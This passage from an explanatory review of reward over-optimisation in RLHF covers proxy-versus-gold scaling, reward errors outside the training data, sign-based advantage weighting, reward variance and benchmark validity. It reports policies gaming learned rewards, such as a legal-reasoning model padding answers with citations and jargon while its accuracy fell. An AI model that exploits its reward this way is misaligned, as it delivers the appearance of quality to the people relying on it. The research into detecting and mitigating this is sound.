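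To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They measured the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. The pattern was similar when they drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed a third of them.

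The evidence is therefore strong that growth is slow, but weaker that it follows √(log M). For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0 per cent of the variation, and it fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. Each increase in data also added new prompts, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied ones.

Aouad and colleagues reweighted sampled responses according to the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective instead of training policies with reinforcement learning. This helps isolate the data premise, because the results don't depend on the limits of a policy network. However, it also leaves out any failure that arises during training, and the 70-billion-parameter model is only a substitute for human judgement.

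### When the policy leaves the data behind

Random error in the proxy cannot by itself explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves centred on 0 with the same variance. On average, half of any high proxy score is then noise, so raising the proxy score from 4 to 8 raises the expected true score from 2 to 4. The expected true score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls as the proxy score rises.

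Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall in the true score to responses outside the reward model's training data. If longer answers are better throughout the data, for example, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher far beyond the point where length helps. Their curves don't prove this explanation, because random errors in the reward model that are occasionally very large can also make the true score fall.

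Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and checked the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses during training. Under standard reinforcement learning, accuracy fell towards 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, the gold score peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then collapsed.

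The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons from the current policy. Gao and colleagues calculate that, if the fitted constants stay the same from round to round, splitting training into k rounds with a new reward model for each adds βd · log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, but going from nine to ten adds only 0.11βd. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

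The effect of the KL penalty is less certain. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so it helped no more than stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. It still shows that optimising the KL-penalised proxy objective well need not improve the true reward.

### When the errors lie where training pushes

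Over-optimisation can occur without a neural network and with only a few possible responses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with a handful of outputs and a known true reward, which averages 0.31 under the starting policy. Two proxies each overrate some output by as much as 0.9. One overrates poor outputs that are rare at first. Optimising it raises the true reward to about 0.67, before those outputs come to dominate and reduce it to 0.40. Optimising the other, which overrates an output that is already common, lowers the true reward from the start.

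The largest error is the same in both cases, so its size doesn't predict the result. Unfamiliar responses can't be the only cause of failure, because the second proxy fails on the most familiar response. The example has finitely many outputs and a policy that can take any form, and the only premise it breaks is that the learned reward is correct. It shows that such failures are possible, but doesn't show how often they happen.

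A larger example takes labelled answers, rather than another model, as the truth. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO against a proxy reward. The proxy reward rose, while accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points: 141 answers went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The responses grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. This is strong evidence that the policy got worse at the task, but weaker evidence about reward models in general, because it concerns one reward in one field.

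Ono and colleagues suggest that errors can do damage by reversing the sign of a response's advantage. GRPO makes responses that score above their group's average more likely and the rest less likely, so such an error trains the policy in the wrong direction. An error that leaves the sign unchanged affects only the size of the update. One wrong score can also reverse the signs of other responses' advantages. If four responses have true scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the third is above the average of 1.5. If the proxy gives the last response a score of 9, the average rises to 3, and training discourages the third response although its own score is correct.

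Their method estimates how easily each sign could flip. The smallest change to the weights of the reward model's final layer that would reverse the sign of response j has size

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

where A_j is the response's advantage, h_j the reward model's internal summary of the response and h̄ the group's average summary. Training then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε sets the degree of caution. Suppose two responses have an advantage of 0.5, and their summaries lie at distances of 1 and 10 from the average. Their signs would flip after changes of 0.5 and 0.05. With ε at 0.1, the first response keeps 80 per cent of its advantage, and the second has its advantage reversed, because its summary is so unusual that the score is not trusted.

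The table compares this method with standard reinforcement learning (a variant of GRPO) and with an ensemble that subtracts a penalty for disagreement between three reward models. It gives the percentage of responses that the gold model preferred to a human-written one.

| Task and policy | Before RL | Standard RL | Ensemble | Sign-based weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
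| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

Standard training improved the summaries in every case but made both policies worse at following general instructions. Over-optimisation is therefore still a problem at this scale, though it doesn't always cancel the benefits of training. Sign-based weighting helped most where standard training did badly. It made little difference to the Qwen summaries and didn't prevent a collapse when the KL penalty was very weak.

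The ensemble used the kind of variance penalty that Hahami and colleagues recommend, so its poor results are a reason to be cautious about pessimism in practice. Ono and colleagues used smaller models in the ensemble to keep the total size similar, but it still performed poorly on the Pythia 1B summaries with larger ones.

These experiments test what happens when data are limited and the learned reward has errors. The true reward again comes from a model, which is an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the two smallest policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the others. Ono and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its gold win rate, which an engineer without access to the true reward could not do.

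### When a correct reward teaches too little

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy poorly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, attribute this to low reward variance, which means that the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the current policy is likely to produce.

Suppose a policy gives each of two responses a probability of almost one half, and a terrible third response a probability of one in a million. A reward model scores them 1, 0.99 and −1. It ranks them correctly and uses the full range of scores, but the policy almost never produces the one response whose score is very different from the others. Policy gradients change a response's logit (the number that sets its probability) at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is its score minus the policy's average score.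 For the best response, this rate is about 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025. If the second response had scored −1, the rate would be about 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is 200 times as high.

Razin and colleagues prove a general lower bound. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Reducing the variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts, by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time by a factor of 10. The bound applies whether we measure progress by the reward model's scores or by the true reward. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that it also makes the higher derivatives small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly.

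This theorem covers any language model that produces tokens one at a time, including a neural network. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps. The constant depends on the response length, the KL penalty and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters.

Two further theorems do assume a tabular policy. The first shows that training a policy with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training it with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. Training with the inaccurate model is faster because it scores one good response much higher than all the others, so its mistakes about the others hardly matter. The second shows that which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy, because different policies produce different responses.

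This failure can therefore happen in a finite environment with a correct reward and unlimited data. The table can represent the best policy, but training may not reach it in a reasonable time. The results on identifiability and regret describe which policy is best, but they do not cover how long it takes to find.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, using the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. They made a sixth from the true reward by shrinking the gaps between scores without changing their order. All six reward models had the same overall scale.

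| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on dataset responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with small gaps raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models. In about the first two passes through the prompts, training on a proxy could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward. The gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with a model's reward variance, −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

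These correlations come from six reward models, one of which the researchers built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so the negative correlation is not a general rule. Accuracy also mattered more as training continued. The true reward levelled off sooner when training used the proxies, and sometimes fell. In a separate test with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model produced the largest gain in that model's own score but not the largest gain in the true reward, because the model was inaccurate.

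### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

If a policy can learn faster from an inaccurate reward than from the true one, some errors must be harmless or even useful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors by their effect on policy gradients. Harmful errors slow or reverse the growth of the true reward, benign errors have almost no effect on it, and beneficial errors speed it up.

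The beneficial case involves mediocre responses. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1 per cent, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30 per cent, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.46, so both responses are above average. The rate of change is the probability times the advantage (the reward minus the average), which is 0.377 for the mediocre response and 0.0015 for the best one. Training therefore moves almost entirely towards the mediocre response. Once the policy nearly always gives that response, the rewards hardly vary, so learning stalls.

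If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, only the best response is above average, and training moves towards it directly. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. By the same mechanism, wrongly giving a bad response a middling score can delay training, even if that score is too low to make it the final choice.

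When a reward model scores a response wrongly, the error is usually benign if the wrong score is below the policy's average score at the start of training, because training discourages the response anyway. The exception is a response that is actually the best one. Errors on very rare responses are also benign, because an error's effect on the gradient is proportional to the response's probability.

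This seems to conflict with the earlier text version of Mirage, where a trick in one response out of 10,000 took over the optimal policy. The difference is training time. The guarantee of Shang and colleagues requires the initial probability of the affected responses to be at most

2ε / (D · exp(10B²T))

where ε is the permitted change in the policy, D the largest error, B the length of the longest feature vector and T the training time. With D and B at 1 and ε at 0.01, the limit is about one in a million when T is 1 and one in 24 billion when T is 2. An error that is harmless in a short run may therefore dominate a long one. Best-of-n selection can find it immediately, since 10,000 samples would include the trick 63 per cent of the time.

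The classification also differs from the earlier notion of equivalent rewards, because an error can change the ranking of policies and still help training. The proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy whose logits are linear in fixed features. The main theorem about mediocre responses also assumes that the features of different responses don't overlap, which makes the policy behave like a tabular one. If the mediocre and best responses have similar features, learning one can help the policy learn the other.

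Shang and colleagues tested the idea by training the language model Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. With partial credit, meaning half the reward for each instruction, the model sometimes learned to follow only the easier one. With an all-or-nothing reward, given only for following both, it learned both. When the instructions were about equally easy at first, either reward usually worked. In other cases, partial credit succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the theory doesn't determine which design to use.

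### Benchmark scores and best-of-n selection

Engineers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. One widely used benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts in six categories, including factuality, mathematics and safety. In most categories the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25 per cent.

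Accuracy ought to matter most for best-of-n selection. This method uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by having each choose the best of 16 responses from an 8-billion-parameter model. Average performance on seven tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score. Most of these tasks have answers that a program can check, so this result depends less on another model's judgement than the gold-model experiments do. But the 113 models varied widely in quality, and a high correlation is easier to get across such a range than among the best few models.

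Results from 2026 are less consistent. *PRMB* (2026) tests reward models on long counselling dialogues and scores the responses they choose by similarity to a counsellor's response. Its benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-n results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. This difference is too small to show that the specialised benchmark is better, and similarity to one counsellor's response is an imperfect measure of quality.

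*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of individual users. Its rank correlation with best-of-n results was 0.26, compared with 0.09 for two similar benchmarks. A measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking was 0.92, but it was also about 0.7 for the two benchmarks with almost no rank correlation. A general accuracy score may therefore be a poor guide to how well a reward model works when users want different things. Such differences also break the theory's premise that a single reward underlies the comparisons.

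### Benchmark scores and reinforcement learning

Benchmark scores predict results less well when the reward model is used to train a policy. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models to train policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with very low benchmark scores tended to produce poor policies. But those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies, about as good as a DPO-trained policy that averaged 60.3.

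Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which came from a different base model than the policy, barely improved the policy. Performance also fell when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used for PPO. Both results fit the theorem of Razin and colleagues that the best reward model depends on the policy, but poor coverage would also explain them, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

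The earlier *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with results after RLHF. *Personalized RewardBench* found a rank correlation of 0.37 between its scores and PPO results, higher than the correlation with best-of-n results. Accuracy therefore does not always predict best-of-n results better than it predicts the results of training.

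Shang and colleagues tried to improve the accuracy measure. Their version does not count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average, since training would discourage those responses anyway. They trained four policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters on 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gain much less well than accuracy on the prompts used for training. ArmoRM again served as the true reward in the main experiments, though they found similar trends with a different reward model and with a GPT judge.

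*R-Align* (2026) reports a more optimistic result for reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. Accuracy on the final choice only weakly predicted performance after RLHF, but a score that also required sound reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with that performance on one benchmark, HelpSteer3. A reward model that chooses correctly for a bad reason, such as length, may fail once the policy learns to exploit that reason. However, this check requires written reasons, and the usual reward model outputs only a single score.

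For reinforcement learning, Malik and colleagues advise engineers to copy the training recipe of the highest-scoring reward model and use it to train a new one from the same base model as the policy, rather than simply downloading that model itself.
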